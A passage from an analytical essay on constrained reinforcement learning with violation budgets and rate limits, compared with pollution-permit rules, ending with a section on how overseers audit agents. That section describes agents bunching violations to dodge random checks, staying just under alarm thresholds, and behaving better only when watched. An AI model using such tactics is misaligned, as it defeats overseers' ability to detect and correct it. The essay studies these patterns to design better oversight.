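If the penalty is too low, it can produce all-or-nothing behaviour. Suppose the budget is 25, $\lambda$ is 1 and each violation gains 1.2 before the penalty. Stopping at 25 violations earns 30, while committing a total of $n$ violations, with $n$ above 25, earns $0.2n$. An agent with 100 opportunities earns most by stopping at 25, but an agent with 1,000 earns most by taking them all, which earns 200. Any $\lambda$ above 1.2 would prevent this. Jiang and colleagues show that the penalty becomes equivalent to a cap on every episode as $\lambda$ grows without limit.

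Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, aim for that cap directly. They add the unspent share of the budget, $z_t$, to the agent's state:

$$z_0=1,\qquad z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t/d}{\gamma}.$$

Sootla and colleagues use $\gamma=1$ in their experiments, so with a budget of 25, each violation lowers $z$ by 0.04. The 25th violation brings $z$ to zero and the 26th makes it negative, after which the agent receives a fixed penalty at every step instead of its usual reward. They prove that if this penalty were infinite and some policy could avoid it, the best policy would stay within budget with probability one and earn the most reward of any policy that did so.

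Real training has to use a finite penalty, but the method worked well on simple tasks. In one, the agent swings up a pendulum while avoiding unsafe angles. Sootla and colleagues added the budget to three standard algorithms and found that every test episode stayed within it, while some episodes with the Lagrangian methods and CPO exceeded it. In a task with a double pendulum, Lagrangian TRPO and CPO pursued reward from some starting positions and safety from others, so that safe episodes offset unsafe ones. A cap on every episode prevented this.

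Including the remaining budget $z$ in the state adds one number for each budget, so the agent may need more training data. In a harder navigation task, a few episodes still exceeded the budget, and in a few others the agent gave up much of its reward to stay safe. On the double pendulum, an agent that still faced the penalty but could not see $z$ left much of its budget unused and performed the task worse. A designer who hides the remaining budget to prevent strategic timing may therefore also get fewer violations, but less reward.

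Like any cap on an episode's total, this one still allows violations in a row. If an agent exceeds the cap by accident, every later step brings the same penalty whether or not the agent violates again, so it has no incentive to stop.

Violations can also bunch at the start of training, when the agent has learned least, and Sauté RL does not prevent this. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers et al., 2022) therefore starts with a strict budget and relaxes it. In its navigation tasks, the budget rose from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. Another version adjusts the budget after each round of training, raising it if costs were well below the planned level and lowering it if they were above. On the pendulum task, this greatly reduced the number of training episodes that went over budget. But an initial burst of violations remained, and training takes more data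 because the agent in effect learns a series of policies.

### Limits at every moment

When each violation costs 1, the anytime limit of McMahan and Zhu permits the same patterns as a cap on every episode. Their method enforces the limit by removing any action that could cost more than the remaining budget, instead of penalising it. If 25 units remain and an action has a 1% chance of costing 30, the agent may not take it, although its expected cost is only 0.3.

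Finding the best policy under this rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently. McMahan and Zhu show that the problem includes the knapsack problem, in which someone must choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. At each step the agent is offered one item, whose value is the reward and whose weight is the cost, and the budget is the bag's capacity. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that satisfies them all is NP-hard, so settling for a slightly lower reward doesn't avoid the difficulty.

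Planning under a cumulative budget is difficult because of how many different violation totals the agent might reach. If a violation can add any fraction to the total, the number of possible totals can double at every step. If each violation adds 1 and the budget is 25, there are only 26 totals, from 0 to 25, and planning takes 26 times as much memory as it would without a budget, which is manageable. Counting violations therefore avoids this doubling, but scoring them by severity may not.

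For such scores, McMahan and Zhu round each cost down to a multiple of a small unit. The agent then earns at least as much reward as the best policy under the exact budget $d$, but may exceed that budget by up to a chosen amount $\varepsilon$. Planning with a budget of $d-\varepsilon$ keeps the agent within $d$, but can sharply reduce the reward. For example, if $d$ is 10 and the only useful action costs exactly 10, planning with a budget of 9.9 rules that action out.

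In tests on knapsack problems, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps. The approximate method handled 100 steps in two seconds when it was allowed to exceed the budget by up to 10%, and in under a millisecond when it was allowed to exceed it by up to 100%.

None of this spreads violations out. If costs measure severity, an agent can use its whole budget on one serious act at the first step. McMahan and Zhu also extend their method to budgets that change over time, which helps limit early bursts. For example, a designer could limit the running total after $k$ steps to $1+0.02k$. The agent could then commit only one violation at the start, but after 950 clean steps it could commit 20 in a row.

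### Checking each action against the budget

Two methods from 2026 turn a budget for the whole episode into a test of each action. The first, *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026), learns only from recorded data. It first ignores reward and estimates $Q(s,a)$, the lowest expected future cost after action $a$ in state $s$. It then trains the agent to maximise reward using only actions for which $Q(s,a)$ is within the remaining budget $d_t$. This removes actions that are harmless now but lead to states the agent can't leave safely.

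If nothing is left to chance, the method subtracts each cost from the budget, and the limit holds in every episode. If outcomes are random, it uses a different update:

$$d_{t+1}=V(s_{t+1})+\frac{d_t-Q(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma},$$

where $V(s)$ is the lowest expected future cost from state $s$. The second term is the spare budget, which is the same whatever happens next. An agent can't plan to overspend it in one outcome and make up the difference in another.

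However, bad luck raises the budget. Suppose $\gamma=1$, the budget is 25, and an action has a 1% chance of leading to 500 unavoidable violations. The expected number of violations is 5, so the agent may take the action. If it leads to the 500 violations, the new budget is $500+20=520$. Otherwise, it is 20. The average is still 25, and Brahmanage and Kumar guarantee only this average in this case. The agent may also use its spare budget in a single run.

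Brahmanage and Kumar tested the method on 38 simulated robot and driving tasks. Average cost was 57%, 67% and 81% of the limit in the three groups of tasks. CAPS, an earlier method, also stayed below the limit on average in all three groups, but earned slightly less reward in two and much less in the other. Results again varied widely even when the average was within the limit. On PointButton1, cost averaged 79% of the limit with a standard deviation of 210%, so some results must have been far above it.

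They also trained agents on records of ships in the Singapore Strait. Their agent completed 88% of its voyages, compared with 73% for CAPS, but came too close to other ships slightly more often. A third method, CCAC, had the fewest close encounters but completed no voyages.

The second method, in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, is a filter that checks an already trained agent while it acts. At step $t$ of an episode with $T$ steps, it divides the remaining budget by the remaining time:

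$$\tau_t=\frac{d-C_t}{T-t+\varepsilon},$$

where $C_t$ is the cost so far and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In dense or changing traffic, the filter lowers this threshold. If the agent chooses an action whose cost is above the threshold, the filter substitutes a safer one. The total then stays within budget, provided that a safe enough substitute always exists and the filter estimates costs accurately.

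In four simulated driving tasks, adding the filter to the same trained agent reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%, so the filter caused the improvement. But the agent without the filter had no protection, so the result doesn't show that dividing up a budget works better than a fixed safety margin.

The formula suits costs that vary by degree, such as how close a car comes to another, but works badly for costs that only count violations. With a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps, the threshold starts at 0.025, so the filter blocks any violation with a cost of 1. As steps pass without violations, the same budget is spread over fewer remaining steps and the threshold rises. When 24 steps remain, it exceeds 1, and unless traffic conditions lower it, the filter lets the agent violate at every remaining step. The rule is meant to spread cost over the episode, but here it would permit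 violations only in a burst at the end.

A fixed threshold avoids this build-up. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* converts a budget $d$ into a threshold of $d(1-\gamma)$ per step, which is 0.25 for a budget of 25 and $\gamma=0.99$. A constant cost of 0.25 per step gives a discounted total of 25. The conversion doesn't suit every task, however, and on CarButton one version of the method either exceeded the original budget or lost most of its reward.

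### Limiting the rate

A rate limit applies to every stretch of time, wherever it starts. In any window of $w$ steps, the agent may commit at most

$$b+rw$$

violations, where $r$ is the steady rate and $b$ is the largest burst. The table compares this with simpler rules. All of them permit an average of 0.02 violations per step in the long run.

| Rule | Longest unbroken run | Most in any 50 steps | Most in any 1,000 steps |
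|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per 1,000 steps, with a reset every 1,000 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 20 in any 1,000 steps | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 per 50 steps, with a reset every 50 | 2 | 2 | 21 |
| 1 in any 50 steps | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| $b=5$, $r=0.02$ | 5 | 6 | 25 |

If the budget resets every 1,000 steps, an agent can use up one budget just before a reset and the next just after it, committing 40 violations in a row. Shortening the period to 50 steps reduces the longest run to two, although the average violation rate over time stays the same.

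The formula $b+rw$ is equivalent to banking permits with a cap on the bank. The agent starts with a balance of $b$, earns $r$ at each step and spends 1 on each violation:

$$k_0=b,\qquad k_{t+1}=\min(b,\ k_t+r-c_t).$$

The agent may not commit a violation that would make the balance negative. With $b=5$ and $r=0.02$, an empty bank takes 250 clean steps to fill. Once the bank is full, the agent loses any further allowance, which gives it some reason to violate sooner. But it can never save up for a burst of more than five, and there is no reset date to violate just before. The balance also has to carry over between episodes. If every episode began with a full bank, the agent could commit five violations at the end of one and five more at the start of the next.

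A designer could replace Sauté RL's $z_t$ with $k_t$ in the agent's state, or block any violation that the balance doesn't cover. The experiments above tested neither approach.

A rate limit reduces reward the most when the best opportunities come close together. Suppose a violation earns a reward of 5 during one stretch of 20 steps and 1 at any of the other 980. An agent limited to 20 violations in any 1,000 steps can commit all 20 during that stretch, for a total of 100. An agent limited to 1 in any 50 steps can commit only one there and 19 elsewhere, for a total of 24. As with pollution permits, this loss is worth accepting only if clustered violations do enough more harm than spread-out ones.

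A rate limit can also make an agent less safe. If $b$ were 1, a car that needs eight steps above the speed limit to overtake a truck would have to slow down after the first one, leaving it in the oncoming lane for longer. Spreading violations out can increase risk when starting a violation is itself dangerous, because the agent starts more of them. If each entry into a hazardous area has a 1% chance of causing a crash, 20 separate entries have an 18% chance of causing at least one, compared with 1% for a single visit that lasts 20 steps.

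The designer can avoid the first problem by setting $b$ to at least the longest run that a safe manoeuvre needs and checking the balance before the manoeuvre begins. The car could then start to overtake only if its balance covered all eight steps, much as Brahmanage and Kumar's method checks future cost before it allows an action. For the hazardous area, it may be better to count entries as well as steps. Counting events also helps when a violation continues by itself. If only steps counted, a robot that knocked over a cup would use up its balance while the cup lay on the floor, even if it did nothing else wrong.

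## How have pollution regulators limited concentration in time?

Regulators have mostly limited how many saved permits firms can use in one season, rather than how much they can emit in one day. The best-documented of these limits had little effect on emissions. A 2023 rule also set daily limits, but the courts halted it before it could produce much evidence.

The table lists the main approaches and gives a matching rule for an agent with a violation budget.

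| Rule for polluters | How it works | Matching rule for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal cap | Firms need permits for the months when pollution does the most harm | The agent has a separate budget for high-risk periods |
| Expiring permits | Firms can't save permits beyond a set date | The agent loses unused budget at each reset |
| Progressive flow control | When firms have saved many permits, some of those permits cover only half a ton each | After the agent has used a set share of its savings, each further violation uses two units |
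| Part-payment | Firms hand over some permits each year and the rest later | The agent pays for part of its violations early and the rest at the end of the period |
| Yearly cut in savings | The regulator cancels saved permits above a ceiling | The designer cancels saved budget above a ceiling |
| Daily emission limit | A plant uses extra permits for emissions above a daily rate | Violations above a daily rate use three units each |
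| Prices that vary with harm | A ton uses more permits at times when it does more damage | The multiplier is higher when a violation would do more harm |

### A penalty for using savings quickly

The NOx Budget programme in the north-eastern United States let firms save unused permits for later summers, which could have allowed emissions well above the budget in a single hot summer. The states therefore adopted progressive flow control, which applies when firms' total saved permits exceed 10% of the season's budget. The states chose 10% after estimating how much extra fossil-fuel power the region might need if nuclear plants were out of service.

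EPA's *Progressive Flow Control in the OTC NOx Budget Program* (2004) gives an example with a budget of 300,000 permits and a bank of 35,000 saved permits. Ten percent of the budget divided by the bank is 30,000/35,000, or about 0.86, so a firm with 1,000 saved permits can use 860 at the normal rate of one per ton. It must use the other 140 at two per ton, so its 1,000 permits cover $860+70=930$ tons.

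More generally, if the budget is $D$ and the bank is $B$, with $B$ above $0.1D$, a firm's $n$ saved permits cover

$$\frac{n}{2}\left(1+\frac{0.1D}{B}\right)$$

tons. A larger bank lowers this figure, but never below $n/2$. Flow control therefore makes a burst of emissions more expensive without setting a maximum. In 2002, when the budget was roughly 215,000 tons, firms could have used their whole bank to emit about 50,000 tons above it. Without flow control, they could have emitted about 79,000 tons above it.

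The penalty applies only when a firm uses saved permits to cover emissions. A firm that keeps them for another year or sells them loses none, so it has a reason to spread their use over several summers.

At a two-for-one rate, each violation uses twice as much of an agent's budget. If the multiplier is 5, the agent should violate at that rate only when it gains more than 10. It would still commit a burst of violations if many opportunities worth more than 10 arrived together, whereas a rate limit would prevent the burst.

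### Emissions below the budget

Firms saved more permits every year, so the share they could use at the normal rate fell.

| Summer | Permits saved beforehand | Share usable at one per ton | Permits used at two per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 43,585 | 50% | 1,822 |
| 2001 | 60,589 | 36% | 9,874 |
| 2002 | 78,746 | 27% | 14,809 |

By the end of 2002 the bank held 94,163 permits, more than 40% of a season's budget. Yet emissions stayed below the budget every summer, as the states wanted.

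EPA doubted that flow control was the reason. The programme was tightening in phases and would soon be replaced by a larger one, and both changes could have affected how many permits firms saved. There was also little use of saved permits for flow control to limit, because firms as a group never needed them to cover a summer's emissions, so the record doesn't show what would have happened in a summer when they did.

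### Permits that were about to lose their value

Firms used 26,505 permits at the two-for-one rate over the three summers, even though the region had a surplus every year. EPA traced about 90% of these permits to the change of programme. When the old programme ended after the 2002 season, the states retired all its permits. Most states gave firms a share of about 25,000 new permits in proportion to the old ones they had saved, but some old permits didn't count.

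No state counted permits from 1999, which made up about 13,300 of the total. Pennsylvania also excluded permits from 2000, and its firms used about 7,400 of those at two per ton. Maryland ignored saved permits altogether, and its plants accounted for about 3,200 more. Firms used almost all the permits that were about to become worthless, and only 566 permits from 1999 remained after the 2002 season.

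This shows that an expiry date encourages firms to use permits, but not that it makes them pollute more. Suppose a firm emits 100 tons and has 100 current permits and 40 old ones about to expire. It can use the 40 old permits to cover 20 tons at the two-for-one rate, use 80 current permits for the rest, and save or sell the other 20. This costs the firm nothing, because the old permits would soon have been worthless.

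An agent usually has only one kind of budget. If all of its unused budget expires at midnight, it can't use the old units first and save newer ones. It can benefit from the expiring budget only by committing more violations. Expiry could therefore affect an agent's violations more than it affected these firms' emissions.

The experience of Los Angeles is a different reason for caution about expiry. Firms there lost an early surplus of about 25,000 RECLAIM permits to expiry. If they had been able to save those permits under flow control, they could have covered at least 12,500 tons of emissions in the power crisis of 2000, even at two permits per ton. That would have eased the permit shortage but allowed more pollution during the crisis. Limits on saving can thus prevent a peak in emissions but cause a peak in costs.

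### Does flow control make trading harder?

One objection to flow control is that a firm can't know what a saved permit will be worth. The discount depends on how many permits all firms save, and EPA calculates it only after they have decided. With a budget of 300,000 permits, a firm that saves 1,000 can cover 1,000 tons if all firms together have saved 30,000, but only 750 tons if they have saved 60,000. The discount may change again the following year.

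Traders accounted for this uncertainty by paying about $150 to $250 less for saved permits than for current ones from 2000 to 2002. Brokers told EPA that the market was still active and that firms could buy and sell easily. EPA concluded that flow control had little effect on the market or on emissions.

Some firms still paid more than they had to. They used about 2,600 saved permits at two per ton even though those permits were not about to lose their value. If a current permit cost $1,000 and a saved one sold for $750 to $850, a firm that needed to cover one more ton could sell two saved permits, buy a current one, and keep the difference of $500 to $700.

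Many firms may have found this too much trouble. The median transaction involved six permits, enough to cover three tons, so at those prices the saving would have been about $1,500 to $2,100. Industrial plants produced nearly 6% of emissions but used about a quarter of these 2,600 permits. They tended to have less trading experience than power companies, and most of their owners had no second plant to move permits to. However, only seven of the 39 industrial plants were involved, too few to establish a pattern.

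When EPA designed the successor programme, it considered basing each firm's discount on that firm's own savings, but kept the regional calculation. An individual discount would be simpler for an agent, because the agent could tell from its own balance how many violations it was allowed, regardless of other agents' savings.

### From seasonal totals to daily peaks

A more basic objection is that flow control applies to a whole summer, while smog builds up over hours and days. On a 100°F day, a power plant is likely to run at full output whatever discount applies to its saved permits. EPA accepted that neither flow control nor the seasonal cap directly limited daily emissions.

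EPA replied that a lower seasonal total also reduces daily emissions. In 2002, average daily emissions from the power plants it examined were about 30% lower than in 1997–1998. Emissions on the highest-emission day fell by nearly as much, to almost the 1997–1998 daily average. Farrell found a much smaller drop in emissions during the highest hour between 1998 and 2001, but that study measured hours instead of days and ended a year earlier.

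The successor programme kept both the seasonal cap and flow control, and its record on peak days was better. According to EPA's *The NOx Budget Trading Program*, average emission rates on the ten days with the highest electricity demand fell every year from 2003 to 2008. These figures don't separate the effects of flow control and the cap, and the cap gave firms a reason to install equipment that also cut emissions on hot days.

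The successor programme also penalised firms that ran out of permits, taking three from their next year's allocation for each ton they couldn't cover. In 2008, only two of 2,568 generating and industrial units fell short, by 63 tons in total, and they lost 189 permits. An agent could face a similar rule, with each violation over budget reducing its next budget by three violations. This would deter it from exceeding its budget, but only if it expected another period and cared about its reward then.

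EPA dropped flow control when a new programme began in 2009. Firms carried over 275,367 unused permits, equal to about 47% of the new seasonal cap, and could use each one to cover a full ton at any time. A bank that large tends to lower permit prices by adding to supply. The end of flow control may therefore have contributed to the low permit prices that McNevin linked to plants running their pollution controls less, but nobody appears to have measured its effect.

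### Paying part of the bill each year

In California's carbon market, a firm hands over permits each year for 30% of its emissions in the previous year. It hands over permits for the rest at the end of a compliance period, which usually lasts three years. A firm that emits 100 tons a year hands over 30 permits after the first year, 30 after the second and 240 after the third.

Part-payment reduces the risk that a firm will build up a large permit debt and then fail to surrender the permits. The reduction is modest in this example, because the firm still owes 240 of its 300 permits at the end. Part-payment also doesn't limit how much a firm can emit in any month, and Holland and Moore's theorem implies that it won't change the timing of emissions in a well-functioning market.

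Applying part of a penalty early would be more useful for an agent that might escape a penalty at the end of a period. Suppose the designer penalizes an agent for its violations only at the end of each month, and sometimes replaces it before then. Applying part of the penalty each day would make at least that part certain. If the training method already subtracts the full penalty at each violation, applying part of it early adds nothing.

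### Daily limits and a yearly cut in savings

In 2023, EPA completed the Good Neighbor Plan to reduce smog that drifts across state borders. The plan covered 23 states and set a seasonal cap on power plant emissions in all of them except California. It also changed the trading rules in three ways that affect timing.

The first change was a daily emission limit for most large coal plants. A plant would use three permits instead of one for each ton it emitted above a set daily rate. EPA wanted plants to run their pollution controls throughout the season, because under a seasonal total a plant could leave them off on some days and make up for it on others. The limit was to start in 2024 for plants that already had catalytic controls.

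The first 50 tons a plant emitted above the daily rate each season were exempt from the extra charge, which gave the plant a small budget it could use at any time. If it emitted ten tons a day above the rate with its controls off, it could turn them off for five days before the charge began, and those could be the five hottest days of the summer.

The daily limit's effect also depended on the price of permits. Suppose it costs $500 in chemicals to remove a ton of NOx. At the higher rate of three permits per ton, emitting a ton costs $600 if a permit costs $200, so the plant saves money by running its controls. If a permit costs $100, emitting a ton costs $300, and the plant saves money by leaving them off.

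The other two changes were meant to prevent permits from becoming that cheap. From 2024, if the bank of saved permits exceeded 21% of the season's budget, EPA would cut it to that level each year to preserve firms' long-term incentive to reduce emissions. With a budget of 300,000 permits, the ceiling would be 63,000. If firms had saved 90,000 in total, each would keep 70% of its savings, so a firm with 1,000 saved permits would keep 700.

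Under flow control, a firm with 1,000 permits in the same situation could cover about 667 tons by using them all at once, but would keep all 1,000 if it waited. The yearly cut limits how large a burst firms can save for, but unlike flow control, it gives a firm that expects to lose 30% of its savings a reason to use them before the cut. A designer who cancels an agent's savings above a ceiling would create the same incentive. The rate limit described earlier avoids a sudden cut because the agent stops earning allowance once its balance is full.

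The last change was to update the budget as power plants closed or ran less, so that it would not become too loose. Slaughter (2023), in *Summary of EPA's Final Rule*, explains that EPA fixed minimum budgets in advance for 2026 to 2029. A budget calculated from recent operating data would replace the fixed one only if it was higher, so until 2030 the updates could loosen the cap but not tighten it. From 2030, EPA would use the calculated budgets alone.

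The plan was never properly tested. Courts first blocked it in several states, and in June 2024 the Supreme Court halted its enforcement against the states and companies that had asked for a stay. EPA's *Good Neighbor Plan 2015 Ozone NAAQS* explains that the Court found the agency had probably failed to answer comments about how the plan would work if some states were not covered. The ruling was not based on whether daily limits or cuts to the allowance bank work.

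EPA then suspended the plan everywhere else and announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider it. The following month, a federal appeals court put the main legal challenge on hold (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *Air Transport Rules*). In January 2026, EPA proposed to approve eight states' own plans instead (EPA, *Interstate Transport Plan Review for the 2015 Ozone NAAQS*, 2026). The Good Neighbor Plan appears to have still been on hold in late 2026. Earlier rules for a less strict smog standard still apply (EPA, *Interstate Transport for the 2015 Ozone NAAQS*).

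### Prices that follow the harm

Regulators could instead charge more for emissions when they do the most damage. Kling and Rubin's exchange rate adjusts the value of permits between years, but smog can also vary by the hour, because it needs sunlight and heat. Resources, a magazine from the research institute Resources for the Future, describes a study of the Northeast and Mid-Atlantic using data from 2001 to 2019. Around Baltimore and Washington, a ton of NOx emitted at 3 p.m. raised the probability of a high-ozone event by almost 3%, compared with about 1% for one emitted at midnight.

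A single permit price does not reflect this difference. Suppose a plant could remove a ton at 3 p.m. for $900 or at midnight for $500, and a permit costs $600 at any hour. The plant would save money by removing only the midnight ton. If a permit cost $1,200 at 3 p.m. and $400 at midnight, the plant would remove only the afternoon ton. Removing the afternoon ton would cost $400 more than removing the midnight ton but prevent three times as much harm.

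Varying the price in this way would cut costs by an estimated 15 to 21% compared with a uniform price. The estimate comes from comparing hypothetical policies, so it doesn't show how firms would respond in practice. But unlike a seasonal cap, a price that varied by the hour would give firms a reason to move emissions away from the afternoon peak.

The saving depends on how well the regulator can predict harm. Suppose an afternoon ton does three times as much harm as a midnight ton on sunny days, but only the same amount on cloudy ones. If a share $q$ of days are sunny, the average afternoon ton does $1+2q$ times as much harm. Removing it is a better use of money than removing the midnight ton only if

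$$\frac{900}{1+2q}<500,$$

which requires more than 40% of days to be sunny. Better forecasts would let the regulator raise the price only on the days that matter. The study found that the hourly pattern was stable over the years, which makes it easier to predict. But NOx can travel for hours or days before it forms ozone, so the regulator must also forecast where the wind will take it.

A designer could raise an agent's multiplier in the same way, for example during hours when a hospital has fewer staff to correct mistakes. The agent would then move violations to hours with a lower multiplier, and could concentrate them there. This is an improvement if each violation does less harm at those hours and a cluster does no extra damage. If clusters do extra damage, the multiplier must also rise with the number of recent violations. Flow control does this crudely by doubling the number of saved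 allowances a firm must use per unit of pollution once it has used a set share of them.

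## How should an overseer measure and audit an agent with a budget?

An overseer needs both random checks and an automatic count of violations over short periods, because random checks alone often miss a burst. The timing of the checks also matters. Some American counties had cleaner air on days when a monitor was running, and fish sellers in Chile learned to evade inspectors who came often.

### What a random audit misses

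Suppose an agent completes 1,000 episodes and commits 20 violations, and an overseer checks a random 50 of the episodes. If the violations fall in 20 different episodes, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1-\binom{980}{50}\Big/\binom{1000}{50}\approx 64.5\%.$$

An overseer who checks a random twentieth of the episodes finds 1 of the agent's 20 violations on average, whether they are spread out or all fall in one episode. In that last case, the overseer finds all 20 violations 5% of the time and nothing the other 95%.

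To have a 95% chance of finding a violation, the overseer would need to check 138 episodes if the violations are spread out and 950 if they are all in one episode. Repeating the audit improves the chance of detection only slowly. If the agent concentrates its violations in one episode out of every 1,000, an overseer who checks 50 of each 1,000 has a 54% chance of missing 12 of those episodes in a row.

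An alarm has the opposite weakness. Suppose software counts violations in every episode and alerts the overseer when an episode contains ten or more. The alarm catches the burst of 20 but misses 20 single violations. An agent that had learned the threshold could also commit nine violations in one episode, nine in another and two in a third. The alarm would not go off, and a check of 50 episodes would find one of those three episodes only 14% of the time. A lower threshold would help, but the software can only count violations it recognises. Random checks by a careful reviewer can find the kinds it misses.

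The penalty can also give an agent a reason to bunch its violations. If the overseer shuts down any agent it catches violating, an agent that spreads 20 violations over 20 episodes has a 64.5% risk of shutdown, compared with 5% if it commits them all in one. A penalty proportional to the number of violations found removes this advantage, because the expected penalty is the same for both patterns.

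### When a burst does more harm

Let $n_i$ be the number of violations in episode $i$, and let $h(n)$ be the harm from $n$ violations in the same episode. The total harm is $\sum_i h(n_i)$. If $h(n)=n$, the way violations are spread across episodes doesn't affect the total. If $h(n)=n^2$, 20 violations in one episode do 400 units of harm, while one in each of 20 episodes does 20 units in total.

*SteinGate* (2026) uses a function of this kind in training. It limits the average of $h(C)$ instead of the average of $C$, where $C$ is an episode's total cost. If $h$ were the square and the limit were 4, an agent could commit two violations in every episode, but it could commit 20 in only one episode out of 100.

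Harm can rise faster than the number of harmful actions because people can only respond so fast. If staff can undo five harmful actions an hour, they can keep up with 20 spread over a day. If all 20 happen at once, the last will go uncorrected for four hours. Bursts can also make damage irreversible. Suppose a company keeps three copies of a database and replaces any lost copy overnight. An agent could delete one copy a day for three days without destroying any data, but if it deletes all three in one afternoon, the database is lost.

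Violations concentrated in a short period do less harm than the same number spread out when the first one causes most of the damage. For example, a company has to change one password if an agent publishes it 20 times in an hour, but 20 passwords if the agent publishes a different one on each of 20 days.

Random checks are therefore least reliable when bursts are most harmful. With squared harm, the burst does 20 times as much damage as the separate violations, but the overseer is about 13 times less likely to find it. In the password case, the overseer is more likely to find the more harmful pattern.

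### What to record

An overseer who records the time of every violation can calculate all the other measures later. Suppose an agent runs ten episodes of 100 steps each week, with a budget of 20 violations that resets after the tenth episode. If the agent uses its whole budget every week, the mean is always two violations per episode.

| Week | When the violations happen | Worst tenth of episodes | Most in any 50 steps | Longest run | Share in the last four episodes | Chance that one random check finds any |
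|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steps 25 and 75 of every episode | 2 | 1 | 1 | 40% | 100% |
| 2 | Steps 41 to 60 of episode 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0% | 10% |
| 3 | Every 20th step of episodes 7 to 10 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 100% | 40% |
| 4 | Nine in episode 2, nine in episode 4 and two in episode 6, ten steps apart | 9 | 5 | 1 | 0% | 30% |

An alarm for ten or more violations in an episode would sound only in week 2. The share of violations in the last four episodes most clearly shows the rush before the reset in week 3. In week 4, two episodes have nine violations, one short of the alarm. That could be chance in a single week, but if many episodes had nine and almost none had ten, the overseer would have reason to suspect the agent was responding to the threshold.

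Experiments on trained agents support recording the longest run of violations and the tail cost, which is the average cost of the worst episodes. Both measures have shown differences that total cost did not. The case for tracking violations near budget resets and limits rests instead on theory and on how people and firms behave.

The log should also identify the kind of violation. In the navigation tasks that Tetteh and Fleming used, the cost of a step is the sum of several yes-or-no signals, so a total cost of 2 can mean two kinds of violation at one moment or the same kind at two moments. To distinguish strategic timing from a response to the task, the overseer also needs to know what the agent stood to gain at each step, how much budget it could see, and when checks took place.

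### Cleaner air on monitored days

There is little clear evidence of strategic timing under emission caps, but there is more under monitoring schedules. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) studied 1,193 American sites where regulators saved money by measuring particle pollution on only one day in six, on dates EPA published in advance. Zou used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution across all six days of the cycle.

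Particle levels were 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. The five unmonitored days did not differ significantly from one another. Zou found no such gap at sites that took measurements every day, or around more than 800 monitors that mostly followed the same calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. At 490 sites that stopped monitoring, the gap was about 2.1% before they stopped and disappeared afterward.

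After those sites stopped monitoring, pollution rose on the days when they would have taken measurements and changed little on the others. This suggests that people had cut pollution only while it was being measured, without moving it to other days. The unmonitored days showed the normal level of pollution.

The response also depended strongly on risk, which the average does not show. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's fine-particle level in the previous month had been above the annual standard of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and was close to zero when the level had been far below it. If a 7% gap lasted and applied equally to ground readings, the true average would be about 15.3, above the standard, when a monitor recorded 14.5. An overseer should therefore compare an agent's watched and unwatched behaviour when it is close to its limit, because an overall average could hide the difference.

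Local governments may have coordinated some of the cuts. They were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue a public air-quality warning, which asks residents to drive less and save energy. But the satellite passed over only once a day, at about 10:30 a.m., and measured squares ten kilometres wide, so Zou could not identify which polluters had cut back.

### Oil at night and fishing without a patrol

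Vollaard (2017), in *Temporal displacement of environmental crime*, analysed surveillance flights over the Dutch part of the North Sea from 1992 to 2011 and found a sudden increase in illegal discharges from ships after sunset. Ships discharged more after dark because the evidence against them was weaker then. Coast Guard aircraft can detect oil by radar at any hour, but in the dark the crew can't confirm by eye that a spot is oil, so a ship's lawyers can contest the evidence in court.

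The design resembles moving an agent's reset date. Sunset shifts with the seasons, which helped Vollaard separate evasion from daily routines on board. An earlier version of the study, *Temporal Displacement of Environmental Crime* (2015), found the effect only after 1999, when rules had become stricter. Discharges had already fallen considerably by then, so ships shifted a fairly small amount into the night.

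The Dutch vessel that inspects fishing boats in the same sea stops patrolling for whole weeks because of holidays, maintenance and international duties. Kastoryano and Vollaard (2023), in *Unseen annihilation*, compared catches in those weeks with catches in neighbouring weeks from 2017 to 2019. Without a patrol, boats landed a larger share of small sole, a sign of illegally fine mesh. They estimate that about 14% of boats switched to illegal nets when the patrol was away.

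That figure leaves out boats that used illegal nets all the time. Similarly, comparing an agent's watched and unwatched episodes measures its response to being watched, but misses any violations it commits in both.

### Random, frequent and announced checks

More frequent monitoring reduced the response in Zou's study. At sites that took measurements one day in three, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant. However, Zou found signs that polluters could still exploit this schedule where no daily monitor was nearby. Random dates could also help, but they are hard to arrange at short notice when staff must collect each filter and send it to a laboratory.

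A randomised trial in Chile found that frequent inspections were less effective than infrequent ones. Chile bans the sale of hake, a threatened fish, every September. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, varied how often inspectors visited markets and how predictable the visits were, and sent surveyors posing as shoppers to see who would sell them hake. Predictable visits became less effective as vendors moved their sales to other days and markets. Frequent visits were less effective because vendors learned sooner how to get around them, for example by hiding the fish.

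Their model shows how this can happen. Suppose a vendor gains 10 by selling hake and pays a fine of 50 if caught, and inspectors come on 30% of days. Selling openly has an expected value of $10-0.3\times 50=-5$, so the vendor doesn't sell. Now suppose that earlier visits have taught the vendor a hiding place that costs 2 to use and works 60% of the time. Selling is then worth

$$10-0.3\times 50\times 0.4-2=2,$$

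so the vendor sells. More visits raise the risk of a fine, but they also teach the vendor how to avoid one.

The results probably differ partly because an air filter is harder to fool than an inspector. By analogy, frequent checks should work well on an agent when they have few loopholes. If they have many, and training rewards the agent for passing, each check gives it a chance to learn the loopholes. The overseer could keep some checks out of training and use them only for measurement.

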